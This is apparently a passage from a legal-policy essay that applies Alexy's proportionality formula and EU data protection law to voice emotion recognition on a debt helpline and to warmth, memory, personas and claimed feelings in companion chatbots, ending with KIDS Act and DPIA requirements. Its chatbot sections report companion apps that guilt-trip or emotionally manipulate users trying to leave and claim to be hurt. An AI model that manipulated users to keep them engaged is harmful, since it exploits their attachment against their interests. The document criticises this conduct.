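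- **R₁** and **R₂** are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Reliable evidence scores 1, plausible evidence 1/2, and an assumption that is merely not evidently false 1/4.

If the result is above 1, the right prevails. Below 1, the measure is justified, and at exactly 1 there is a tie.

Under both Alexy's definition of I₂ and the EDPS's rule about added value, the assessor has to ask what distressed callers would lose if the supplier left the software off and kept its staff and keypad.

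The grades double at each step so that a right gains force faster as the intrusion deepens. Alexy illustrates this with a nine-grade scale and an absurd law that imprisons someone for life for dropping a cigar stub in the street. If the grades ran evenly from 1 to 9 and judges subtracted one side from the other, freedom would outweigh the law's benefit by 8 points. With doubling and division, it outweighs the benefit by 256 to 1.

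The reliability values can decide whether an intrusion is justified. Germany's constitutional judges upheld a ban on cannabis although the evidence that it was necessary was only plausible. Alexy infers that they cannot have regarded the ban as more than a moderate interference with liberty, because even a serious danger to public health would give the aim's side only 4 × 1/2 = 2. With equal abstract weights, plausible evidence can therefore never justify a serious and certain intrusion, which outweighs even the greatest benefit on the scale by 4 to 2.

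### Working the formula for the helpline

The distress alert, as the vendor sells it, analyses every caller, stores the score with the recording, and lets callers refuse only by hanging up. An assessor could reasonably call that a serious intrusion, and it is certain to happen, so the right's side is 4 × 1. The benefit is moderate, because some of the 64 extra callers would be spared real hardship but others would have reached an adviser on a later call. The evidence for it is plausible, because the supplier has measured the software's accuracy but has not yet shown that it helps more people reach an adviser. The aim's side is therefore 2 × 1/2. With equal abstract weights, the ratio is 4, and privacy clearly prevails.

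If the supplier analyses only callers who have agreed to it and deletes each score when the call ends, the assessor regrades the intrusion as light. The right's side falls to 1 × 1, the aim's side stays at 1, and the two sides tie.

A colleague might dispute the new grade, pointing out that a voice reveals feelings the caller meant to hide, that customers in arrears feel pressure to agree, and that the child in the background did not consent. If she grades the intrusion as moderate, the result is 2 and privacy prevails again, although both assessors are looking at the same software and facts.

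The table gives the result for each combination of grades, again with a certain intrusion and equal abstract weights.

| | Moderate benefit, plausible evidence | Moderate benefit, reliable evidence | Serious benefit, plausible evidence | Serious benefit, reliable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light intrusion | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Moderate intrusion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Serious intrusion | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

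Four of the twelve results are ties, and each tie is next to a result that goes the other way. Moving one grade doubles or halves the answer, so in a close case the verdict depends on the choice between two neighbouring grades. A finer scale would not fix this, because neighbouring grades in Alexy's nine-grade version also differ by a factor of two. The formula is therefore useful for clear-cut cases and for showing assessors exactly where they disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement.

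The intrusion outweighs the benefit in the case of the cancellation warning. The supplier stores a guess about what the caller intends to do and uses it in its own commercial interest. With a serious intrusion, a light benefit and plausible evidence, the result is 4 ÷ 1/2 = 8. Even if the intrusion were light, the result would still be 2.

Different abstract weights can matter when life is at stake. Suppose a crisis line wants to use software to detect callers at risk of suicide, and an assessor gives life an abstract weight of 4 and private life 2. A serious intrusion on private life scores 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, and a serious benefit supported by plausible evidence scores 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8. Dividing the intrusion by the benefit gives 1, a tie. With equal weights, the ratio would have been 2, which would have stopped the project. With the original weights and good evidence, it would fall to 1/2.

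### What happens in a tie

As Alexy explains in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, a tie between benefit and intrusion leaves the legislature free to take the measure or not, but a company cannot claim that freedom. Under data protection law, a supplier relying on its legitimate interests may process data unless the callers' rights override those interests, so on that wording a tie lets it go ahead. But if a caller objects, a tie is no longer enough, because Article 21 of the GDPR requires the supplier to stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests.

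### Safeguards and what they cost

Safeguards can change the result, as deletion and the opt-in did for the helpline, but they can also reduce the benefit. If only half of callers agreed to the analysis, the software might find 32 extra people a day instead of 64. An assessor might then regrade the benefit as light, making the result 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2, and privacy would prevail even over the milder version. The opt-in also calls for a new necessity test, because callers too proud to press a key for help may be just as reluctant to let software listen for distress. The opt-in version would then find few people whom the keypad misses. This is why the EDPS tells lawmakers to repeat both tests after every change.

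The supplier should start with safeguards that don't make the software worse at finding distressed customers, such as deleting the score at the end of the call and letting the caller's answer override it. Limiting the software to the arrears line would make it less effective, because it would miss those who have kept up their payments by skipping meals.

The EDPS also recommends regular re-evaluation and sunset clauses, which end a measure unless it is renewed. A sunset clause suits the helpline because the evidence that the measure achieves its aim is weak. The supplier could run the milder version for six months and switch it off unless the trial shows that more people reach an adviser. Reliable evidence would lower the result from 1 to 1/2 if the intrusion is light, and from 2 to 1 if it is moderate.

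Safeguards cannot always make a measure proportionate. The EDPS finds it difficult to imagine any that would have made the psychologist's report on F's sexual orientation proportionate, because the intrusion was so intense.

### Can anyone weigh privacy against help?

*Rights in the Balance* (Mathews, 2021) reviews the legal scholar Francisco Urbina's argument that this kind of weighing is not rational. Urbina calls two things incommensurable when they share no property that one could be judged to have more of than the other. Privacy and help with a bill would be an example. He compares a judge to a house buyer who must choose between a small, pretty house and a large, ugly one. She can choose by tossing a coin or keeping a promise to her mother, but she cannot rationally conclude that one house is better overall.

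Alexy replies that judges compare how important the benefit and the intrusion each are from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. He argues that a shared point of view and a scale are enough for this comparison. Aharon Barak proposes social importance as the common measure instead. Urbina answers that these measures only hide the problem, because each is made up of the same unlike things.

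Mathews, who has defended proportionality in his work with Stone Sweet, thinks Urbina sets too high a standard for what counts as a reason. A buyer can sensibly choose a slightly less attractive house with twice as many bedrooms without a common unit for looks and space. By Urbina's logic, Mathews adds, she could not even decide which house was prettier if one had better proportions and the other nicer paint. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, disagrees with both camps but also concludes that proportionality can survive the problem.

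Mathews's reply is convincing when one side clearly outweighs the other, as in his own example. It helps less with the opt-in alert, where neither side does. Alexy's reply depends on everyone judging from the constitution's point of view, which is a weakness when a company does the weighing. An assessor paid by the supplier may slip into grading benefits by their value to the supplier. The remedy is to grade a benefit by what it does for the people whom the aim concerns.

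### Do rights lose their priority?

Urbina also objects that balancing rests on a misunderstanding of what a right is. He argues that justice concerns who is entitled to what, and that adding up interests as efficiently as possible does not determine that. Ronald Dworkin's followers make a related point when they describe rights as trumps that normally defeat competing interests. Stavros Tsakyrakis titled his critique *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?*.

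Alexy answers the charge that proportionality ignores rights with his doubling scale, which makes a serious intrusion very hard to justify. *Constitutional Proportionality and Moral Deontology* (2021) also rejects the charge, but finds that in practice proportionality resembles utilitarian balancing and leaves room for arbitrary judging.

The doubling scale does not protect rights from a generous description of the benefit, so the assessor still needs a precise aim.

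Other defenders of proportionality, including Mattias Kumm and Kai Möller, drop the image of a scale and treat the last stage as an open question about whether the reasons for limiting a right are strong enough. Urbina objects that this leaves judges with nothing to guide them, like a castaway whose fellow survivors appoint her to settle disputes by her own sense of justice. Her decisions would be unpredictable and open to improper influence. Mathews replies that real judges work from a constitutional text and earlier rulings. A company's assessor is closer to the castaway's position than a constitutional judge is, because she has the Charter and the GDPR but few rulings on emotion recognition, and her employer wants a particular answer.

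### Do the numbers hide the judgement?

Jürgen Habermas argued that weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively" because there are no rational standards for it. Tsakyrakis calls proportionality a misguided quest for precision and objectivity. In a later article, *Total Freedom*, he suggests that judges like proportionality because it eases their anxiety about their own legitimacy. Thomas Riehm criticises Alexy's formula, arguing that Alexy does not make clear how he builds the scale and that the method breaks a basic rule of arithmetic.

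Alexy agrees that the formula cannot determine whether an intrusion is light or serious. Each number stands for a proposition, such as "the interference with free expression is serious", which someone has to defend with arguments, including moral ones. In the *Titanic* case, the judges had to explain why "cripple" was humiliating. Alexy borrows Barak's phrase to say that such a structure brings "order into legal thought".

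*Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (Möller, 2012) argues that a flaw in one author's theory or one court's decision does not discredit the principle of proportionality. Möller's rejoinder to Urbina, *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, explains balancing as a moral argument about how much of each value to protect, not a mechanical weighing.

The opt-in example supports both sides. Habermas is right that the verdict came from the choice between "light" and "moderate" rather than from the formula. But the two assessors could say what they disagreed about, and could go on to argue about pressure on customers in arrears and children in the background. If a company reports only that "the assessment scored 1", the score looks like a measurement, and a reader cannot tell that a colleague would have scored it 2. The supplier should record the grades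 with the reasons for them, and leave the quotient out of any summary for managers.

### Uses that no benefit can justify

An assessor may not weigh absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, against a measure's benefits. The EDPS adds that when privacy and an absolute right both count against a measure, the assessor may not balance privacy either. The Charter also declares human dignity inviolable, so if a use of emotion recognition violated dignity, the assessor would not need to weigh its benefits.

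Alexy can accommodate this in two ways. He can give a principle infinite abstract weight, so that it always prevails, or he can keep weighing it against other principles and regard some intrusions as so extreme that hardly any reason could justify them. He takes the second approach to public humiliation like that in the *Titanic* case.

In *F*, the Court of Justice also chose to weigh the benefit against the intrusion. It ruled out the tests without declaring that they destroyed the essence of private life. An assessor who says that a commercial helpline destroys it would be going further than the Court did in a case about an asylum seeker.

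Urbina prefers fixed categories to case-by-case weighing, and the AI Act's ban on reading employees' emotions is one such category. Weighing will usually stop the worst of the uses that lawmakers have left open. A debt collector might use voice software to find the moment when a debtor sounds most frightened, and then press for payment. The intrusion is serious and certain. Even if the collector could prove a moderate benefit to its business, the result would be 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the debtor's rights would prevail.

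But a collector close to bankruptcy could call its loss serious. If its results were proven, the ratio would be 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a tie, and the collector might claim that it was free to go ahead. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to rule out, before the weighing starts, any use of people's distress against them.

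## Applying the three stages to simulated rapport

Many people open a chatbot because it is warm, whereas people don't ring an energy supplier to have their voices analysed. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The proportionality test is awkward to apply to rapport that users seek out, because the test assumes that one party imposes a measure on another.

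A user's wish for simulated rapport does not settle whether it is proportionate. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between serving what a person wants now and what she wants on reflection. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves only the first. A lonely man may enjoy tonight's conversation and also wish he saw more people. The assessor cannot treat his download of the app as consent to whatever attachment follows, but he did have far more choice than a customer in arrears.

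The provider is usually a private company. Most of the proportionality test applies to companies through data protection law, which governs what a company stores about a user more than what its chatbot tells them.

Any harm from simulated rapport builds up slowly. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there, and suggests coming back to talk whenever they feel misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot at the expense of other people. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* calls weaknesses that arise through use "emergent vulnerabilities". An assessment written before launch can list only groups that are already vulnerable, such as children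 and people in debt, so it will miss people whom the product makes vulnerable later.

The user's rights can also support both allowing and restricting a feature that simulates rapport. The Charter protects his private life, which includes whom or what he confides in, and his freedom to receive information. It also protects his mental integrity, and a product that influences his attachment may reduce his control over his own life. A company that adds such a feature therefore has to justify its effect on the user's mind, while a state that bans it has to justify the ban's effect on his private life. Both may be hard to justify.

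### Splitting rapport into features

As with the helpline's software package, the assessor should test each feature separately, whatever the product is called. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and the design.

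*Model State Law*, a draft bill from the American consumer group Public Citizen, shows how a lawmaker might name the features. It separates "feeling simulation" (the chatbot presents itself as having emotions or desires) from "relationship simulation" (it acts as a friend, partner or therapist) and "companionship nudging" (it prompts the user to come back for support). The table divides the features slightly more finely.

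| Feature | Example | Aim that would serve the user |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | "That sounds like a hard week" | Comfort |
| Memory | Asking how yesterday's exam went | Continuity, and noticing a crisis |
| Persona | A named character with tastes and a past | Entertainment, easier conversation |
| Claimed feelings | "I missed you" | A sense of being valued |
| Resisting goodbyes | "You're leaving already?" | Hard to name one |

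The last column leaves out "engagement" as an aim because every feature in the table would serve it. A provider that advertises relief from loneliness should test the features against that aim instead.

### Suitability: does rapport relieve loneliness?

The best evidence for a benefit is short-term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) followed people for a week. Loneliness fell after each daily session with a chatbot, and on four of the seven days the chatbot users were significantly less lonely after their session than a control group. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week. The researchers measured the chatbot users' loneliness straight after a pleasant conversation, so the study shows immediate comfort but provides little evidence about the following month.

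Three longer trials randomly assigned participants to different conditions. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues ran the largest trial, with the British adults they had surveyed.

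| Trial | Participants and length | What the groups used | Loneliness and well-being | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, 21 days | Companion chatbot or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health | Word games proved more habit-forming |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 28 days | ChatGPT by text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Slightly less loneliness with either voice than with text | Less dependence with either voice than with text |
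| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, 4 weeks | Five versions of one model, from cold to very warm | No difference in emotional or social health | More attachment to the warm versions |

The finding about habit comes from a check four weeks after the word-game trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this finding as a complication for the claim that companions are inherently addictive. On days 7 and 14, the chatbot group also reported a stronger desire to connect with other people than the word-game group did. The chatbot may have encouraged them to be sociable, or it may have left them wanting something it did not provide.

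Fang and colleagues asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly across the whole sample, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain both changes. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But they chose how long to chat, so dependence may have caused the long sessions instead of resulting from them.

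The apparent advantage of the engaging voice also needs careful interpretation. The analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, but participants with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day on it, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text. If a warm voice keeps people talking and long use increases dependence, a comparison at equal time misses that effect. The advantage also shrank among heavy users.

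Kirk and colleagues controlled warmth more precisely. They made Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, more or less "relationship-seeking" with a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal activations. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings, claimed life experiences and showed interest in the relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. Participants talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

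The warm versions lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than the cold ones, but the lift faded over the month. People also found the warm versions more engaging, though the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The average difference in emotional health, measured by questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being, was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way. This rules out all but a very small average effect, but an average across a general sample could miss a real benefit for the loneliest users.

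Meanwhile, attachment grew. Users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points) and a greater intention to seek AI companionship in future (about 6 points). Based on questionnaire answers rather than clinical diagnosis, Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, as they would with a companion, it was one more for every 11.

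*Living with AI Companions* (2026) supports the same conclusion outside the laboratory, reporting that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less human contact. This predictive link cannot rule out that people who were already withdrawing from others turned to AI.

On this evidence, warm chatbots are suitable for giving comfort during a conversation. The evidence does not show that they are suitable for relieving loneliness over weeks, and a provider that claims this effect should test it in a trial with lonely people and a control group that does something else.

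### Necessity: what is left when a feature goes?

Knox and colleagues define harm by comparing a companion with two alternatives, a world without it and a world with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is equivalent to the necessity test. For rapport, the less intrusive alternative is usually the same chatbot with one feature removed.

**Warm tone.** Participants in the Kirk trial rated warm and cold versions almost equally helpful, 0.2 points apart out of 100, so warmth is unnecessary if the aim is to answer questions. If the aim is comfort, some warmth is needed, and the question is how much. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting, halfway between the unmodified model and the warmest version, and was lower at the warmest, perhaps because people found it excessive. A provider that toned down an effusive chatbot could therefore increase dependence. The researchers estimate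 that the median model released in 2025 sat a little over halfway from the unmodified model to that peak, so the milder alternative is a chatbot cooler than the current norm. But 15.8% of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end felt worse for it, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

**Memory.** Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a model with access to their earlier conversations. Memory had no effect on how much people liked the chatbot and little effect on attachment, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and more conscious. Users still found warm versions personalised without any memory. Developers could therefore probably remove memory from a companion chatbot without making it much less comforting, but doing so might not reduce dependence much. A month of short chats may be too brief to show the effects of memory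 over a year.

**Persona and claimed feelings.** No experiment described here isolates the effect of a chatbot's persona or its claims to have feelings. The steering vector changed humour, personality and claims of emotion together, so the trial cannot establish which of them produced the attachment. People who used the warm versions for a month did move about 5 points towards believing that AI really is conscious, a shift that did not appear after one session. A chatbot can acknowledge a hard week without saying that it suffered through the week too. Until someone tests these two kinds of reply against each other, a provider that wants to keep the claim of feelings has no evidence that comfort depends on it, and the provider should have to supply that evidence.

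Knox and colleagues give a reason to worry about these claims in particular. Users of Replika, a companion app, have described feeling guilty for "abandoning" a companion by deleting the account or leaving it idle, and some companions reportedly respond that they are hurt or afraid. A user who stays because he thinks the software would otherwise suffer is acting on a need that nobody has shown to exist.

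**Resisting goodbyes.** An audit of six major companion apps, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, found that five used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, including guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. These tactics significantly increased engagement, so they are suitable if engagement is the aim. For any aim that serves the user, a plain goodbye works at least as well, so this is the one feature that fails necessity without much argument. A gentler ending is also easy to design. Knox and colleagues mention the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet that could find a partner and leave its owner happily instead of dying.

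Companies may offer disclosure as the less intrusive alternative to changing any of these features. The AI Act already requires disclosure in many cases, and New York requires a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, consider reminders easy to provide and worth having, but point out that people can feel strongly about a chatbot while knowing what it is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* adds that this knowledge can even increase trust and self-disclosure, especially in socially anxious users. Reminders can correct the belief that a companion is human, but users can become dependent without holding that belief.

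### Balancing in four deployments

The intrusion and the benefit both depend on where the features appear. The table gives a provisional judgement for each feature in four products.

| Feature | Adult companion app | Mental health aid | Children's homework assistant | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Acceptable | Acceptable, in moderation | Encouragement only | Acceptable |
| Memory | If the user chooses it | Probably justified for safety | Schoolwork only | Case history only |
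| Persona | Acceptable | Doubtful | Doubtful | A name at most |
| Claimed feelings | Doubtful | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Resisting goodbyes | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |

In the **adult companion app**, rapport is the product, and the user has chosen it. Fraser and colleagues caution against treating such users as ill. Many value a companion that is reliable and carries no social risk, and it often complements their human relationships. Dependence is still a harm. If 100,000 people used a warm companion for emotional conversations and the Kirk result applied, about 9,000 more would show the dependency pattern than if they had discussed neutral topics with a cold one.

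Alexy's weight formula gives different results for a state ban on warm companions for adults and for a provider's decision to offer them. The ban's intrusion on private life would be moderate and certain (2 × 1), while the harm it would prevent is moderate but only plausible (2 × 1/2). The ratio is 2, so the ban fails. The provider's intrusion on the user's autonomy is moderate but only plausible (2 × 1/2), while the benefit, a brief lift in mood, is light but well supported (1 × 1). The result is a tie, which under data protection law would let the provider go ahead. In both cases, the weak evidence of harm halves its score, which favours both the user's freedom to have a companion and the company's freedom to sell one.

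A **mental health aid** has more to offer and more fragile users. The Kirk trial is a poor guide to its benefit because the researchers studied a general-purpose model, not one trained for therapy. But the trial does count against using a general chatbot as a substitute, since participants who spent the month discussing their emotions had marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Memory should also be weighed differently here, because a system that forgets overnight that a user mentioned suicidal thoughts is more dangerous than one that remembers. Researchers quoted in Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* think telling users that they are talking to AI is not enough to protect vulnerable groups, and want enforceable safety and monitoring standards for systems that imitate human behaviour.

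The case for simulated rapport is weakest for the **homework assistant**. Its aim is learning, warmth did not increase helpfulness in the adult trial, and a child whose school has chosen the product cannot easily refuse it. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI, 14% said that they confided in it. A provider therefore cannot assume that children will use a homework assistant only for schoolwork, even though it isn't sold as a friend. Parents also underestimated use at that age: 40% of these children used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26% did so by their parents' estimate. The assistant can still encourage a child after a wrong answer, which is ordinary teaching, without pretending to be a friend.

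In **customer service**, dependence is a minor risk because contact is short. In the Kirk study, a chatbot's warmth in a single session had no measurable effect a month later. New York and California both exclude customer service bots from their companion laws. The assessor should check whether the company uses customers' liking for the chatbot to sell to them. The warm versions made people feel better understood (by 10 points) and slightly more willing to share personal information. A chatbot that uses that trust to talk a customer out of cancelling has the same problem as the debt collector's voice software, though in a milder form.

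*Frictionless Love* (2026) makes a related criticism of existing research: it rarely distinguishes an AI romantic partner from an AI therapist, although users want very different things from them. The verdicts in the table rest on general trials and judgement, so an assessor who has evidence about a specific product should prefer that evidence.

### What regulators have chosen

Italy's data protection authority acted early against Replika, ordering the company to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and later fining it €5 million under the GDPR. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists inadequate age verification among the grounds. The authority could act against the company because the app handled personal data.

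The EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions when Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the field for the European Parliament in May, although the AI Act, the GDPR and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) may cover parts of the field. The AI Act bans some manipulative and exploitative practices, but *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the Act's safeguards in this area "feeble".

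On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, a regulation on children's use of digital services. Article 14 covers AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can access. Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their systems may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers must assess the risks before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. Social networks, video platforms and games that embed such a chatbot may not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

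The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to protect minors from risky services and AI systems and to replace diverging national rules with a single set. Roeingh reports that the preamble gives two reasons for the memory rule: persistent memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information, and it lets them reinforce harmful patterns. The first reason, privacy, is stronger. The Kirk trial found little sign that memory drives attachment, at least in adults over a one-month period, whereas a record of what a child has confided is clearly sensitive whatever its effect on the child's feelings.

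The proposal does reasonably well at the necessity stage. The Commission chose an age limit for social media that would stop children under 15 from opening an ordinary account by themselves, but it did not set one for chatbots. Restricting design features is milder than excluding children, because they can still use a chatbot that helps them.

The balancing stage is closer. Damage to a child who is still learning how to form relationships could be serious, but the evidence is at best plausible, because Kirk and colleagues tested adults and the participants in the MIT Media Lab trial had an average age of 40. The aim therefore scores 4 × 1/2 = 2. If losing a simulated friend is a moderate and certain intrusion on the child's private life, the two sides tie, which leaves the legislature free to act. If a court rated the evidence about children as only "not evidently false", the aim's score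 would drop to 1 and the restriction would fail, unless the court also rated the intrusion as light.

The duties also burden adults, because they apply by default unless the provider has established through age checks that the user is over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). An adult who wants a companion with a memory would have to prove their age to a company that will also learn private things about them. This resembles the helpline's problem of analysing everyone to find a few, and the balance depends on how little an age check can reveal about the user.

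For adults, the Commission has pointed to consumer law. The Digital Fairness Act should address many of the manipulative designs that the KIDS Act targets, but it was still forthcoming in late September 2026, so there was no legal wording to test against the three stages.

China has taken a more interventionist approach. Draft rules on human-like AI services, which its internet regulator published in December 2025, would require providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene when they find extreme emotion or addiction, prompt a break after two hours of continuous use, and let users of companionship services leave without obstruction. The rule on leaving directly addresses the least justified feature, making it hard for users to leave. Providers can prompt breaks by tracking time alone. But the duty to assess emotions, a safeguard against simulated rapport, would create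 the other intrusion by turning every companion into an emotion recognition system. Under EU law, a provider would have to show that reading every user's emotions was strictly necessary to protect the minority at risk.

### Objections to the KIDS Act's wording

Roeingh mainly objects that nobody can say where attachment ends and dependency begins. A child may return to the same companion and find comfort in it without harm. It becomes a problem when the chatbot acts upset that the child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from people. A design that is harmless for a 17-year-old may also harm a 10-year-old. Under the proposal, providers would be expected to predict all this before launch.

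The word "likely" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the individual child or to children as a group. If one extra user in 23 develops signs of dependency, the feature is unlikely to make any particular child dependent, but among a million children it would almost certainly affect tens of thousands. Providers will prefer the individual reading and regulators the group reading. The legislature could add a sentence specifying which applies.

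"Simulating a relationship" is no clearer. A bot that never calls itself a friend can still feel like one if it is consistently empathetic, agreeable and human-like. Roeingh notes that such behaviour can come from how developers train the model, which Article 14 does not expressly address. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that chatbots could no longer play "human friends" to minors. Her description is broader than the text, which prohibits simulation only where dependency is likely.

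Micro and small enterprises need not monitor their systems after deployment, even though a small company can have a great many users. Because the harm builds up gradually, a provider would be most likely to see it through this monitoring.

The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports bringing companions and general chatbots under one framework, but calls for clearer definitions and independent verification of the protections. Verification would help with the prediction problem. Before any child used a feature, an outside tester could try it switched on and off with adult volunteers, as Kirk and colleagues did, though the results would be only a proxy for its effects on children.

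*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, objects to bans and sweeping restrictions in general and argues that transparent parental controls respect the differences between families. This is a necessity argument, but the French survey suggests that many parents don't know how often their younger children use AI, so controls that rely on parents' attention would miss some of the children who need them. Controls that are on by default would partly solve this problem, but they would differ little from the Commission's approach.

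### A general duty of care instead?

Fraser and colleagues think that rules about particular features will always be too narrow. They sort current regulation into "locks and blocks" (age limits and content filters), measures aimed at unhealthy relationships, and accountability measures such as reporting. They want all of these and also a general duty of care, requiring providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. They justify this duty by pointing to companies' power over users. Companies profit from users' emotional reliance while families and public services deal with the consequences, and in many areas of law those who benefit from other people's reliance owe them more.

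The duty would suit gradual harm better than a one-off assessment does because it would continue after launch. A provider would have to respond when its own data showed people chatting late into every night. The duty would also cover new manipulative features without a legislature having to name them first, and it would apply even if the company processed no personal data. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* proposes extending such a duty from chatbots to the AI agents that people will come to rely on in their daily routines.

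A provider would also need to take care when removing a feature. When OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's emotional style, users protested and reported a sense of loss, and Replika's attempt to deal with overdependence had a similar result. After launch, switching to a milder design caused harm of its own. Fraser and colleagues recommend gradual changes with adequate notice. An assessor could also ask, before launch, how the provider would withdraw the feature if later evidence no longer supported it.

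However, "best interests" is as open to argument as "dependency". Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that companies would press for certainty about their liabilities. They also acknowledge that similar pressure turned the British plan for a broad online duty of care into fairly specific rules, with protection from liability for companies that complied. They propose limiting the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness and developing guidance with industry, but a completed checklist would not count as proof of care. They leave a full theory of the duty for later work.

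The duty also risks paternalism toward adults. If a widower is happier talking to an AI companion every evening than he was in silence, a provider that cut him off for his own good would be interfering with his private life, and it has no more right than a legislature to decide how he spends his evenings. A duty to let him leave easily, avoid false appeals to his sympathy, and notice when he is in crisis would protect him without making that choice for him.

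## Recording the test in an impact assessment

EU law requires many organisations to write down their assessment before they switch a system on. Until May 2018, companies had to notify regulators of most of their data processing. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA* that the GDPR replaced that duty with one to assess their own risks and show how they did it. The energy supplier therefore doesn't usually need permission to launch the distress alert. If a regulator later asks why it went ahead, the written assessment is its main evidence.

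### When the GDPR requires a DPIA

Article 35 always requires a DPIA in three situations:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale processing of special category data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place

The distress alert probably falls outside all three, because it only prompts an offer of help. Using the score to refuse customers a payment plan would probably fall under the first.

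In other cases the company has to judge whether the risk is likely to be high. The Article 29 Working Party published nine criteria for this, and advised that processing that meets two of them will usually need a DPIA. The helpline meets at least five, because it scores people, uses highly personal data, operates on a large scale, includes vulnerable callers and relies on new technology. A supplier that skipped the DPIA would risk a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

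### What the document must contain

A DPIA has four required contents:

1. a description of the processing and its purposes, including any legitimate interest the company relies on
2. an assessment of necessity and proportionality
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights
4. the measures that will deal with those risks

The proportionality test belongs in the second item, but companies can easily neglect it by concentrating on the third. A risk assessment usually multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity. The supplier could make that number small by deleting every score when the call ends, but the alert would still be unnecessary if a keypad question brought just as many distressed callers to an adviser.

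Many companies have a data protection officer (DPO), who advises them on data protection law and monitors whether they follow it. A company with a DPO must seek the DPO's advice on the DPIA. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. For the helpline, a debt advice charity could speak for callers in arrears.

If the risk is still high after safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts. The regulator has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases, so the consultation could take 14 weeks. The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is high, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to rate it low. Low ratings do not rule out a fine, though. Rijo reports that FC Barcelona received one under Article 35 after rating 14 of 17 risks as low.

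### The European template

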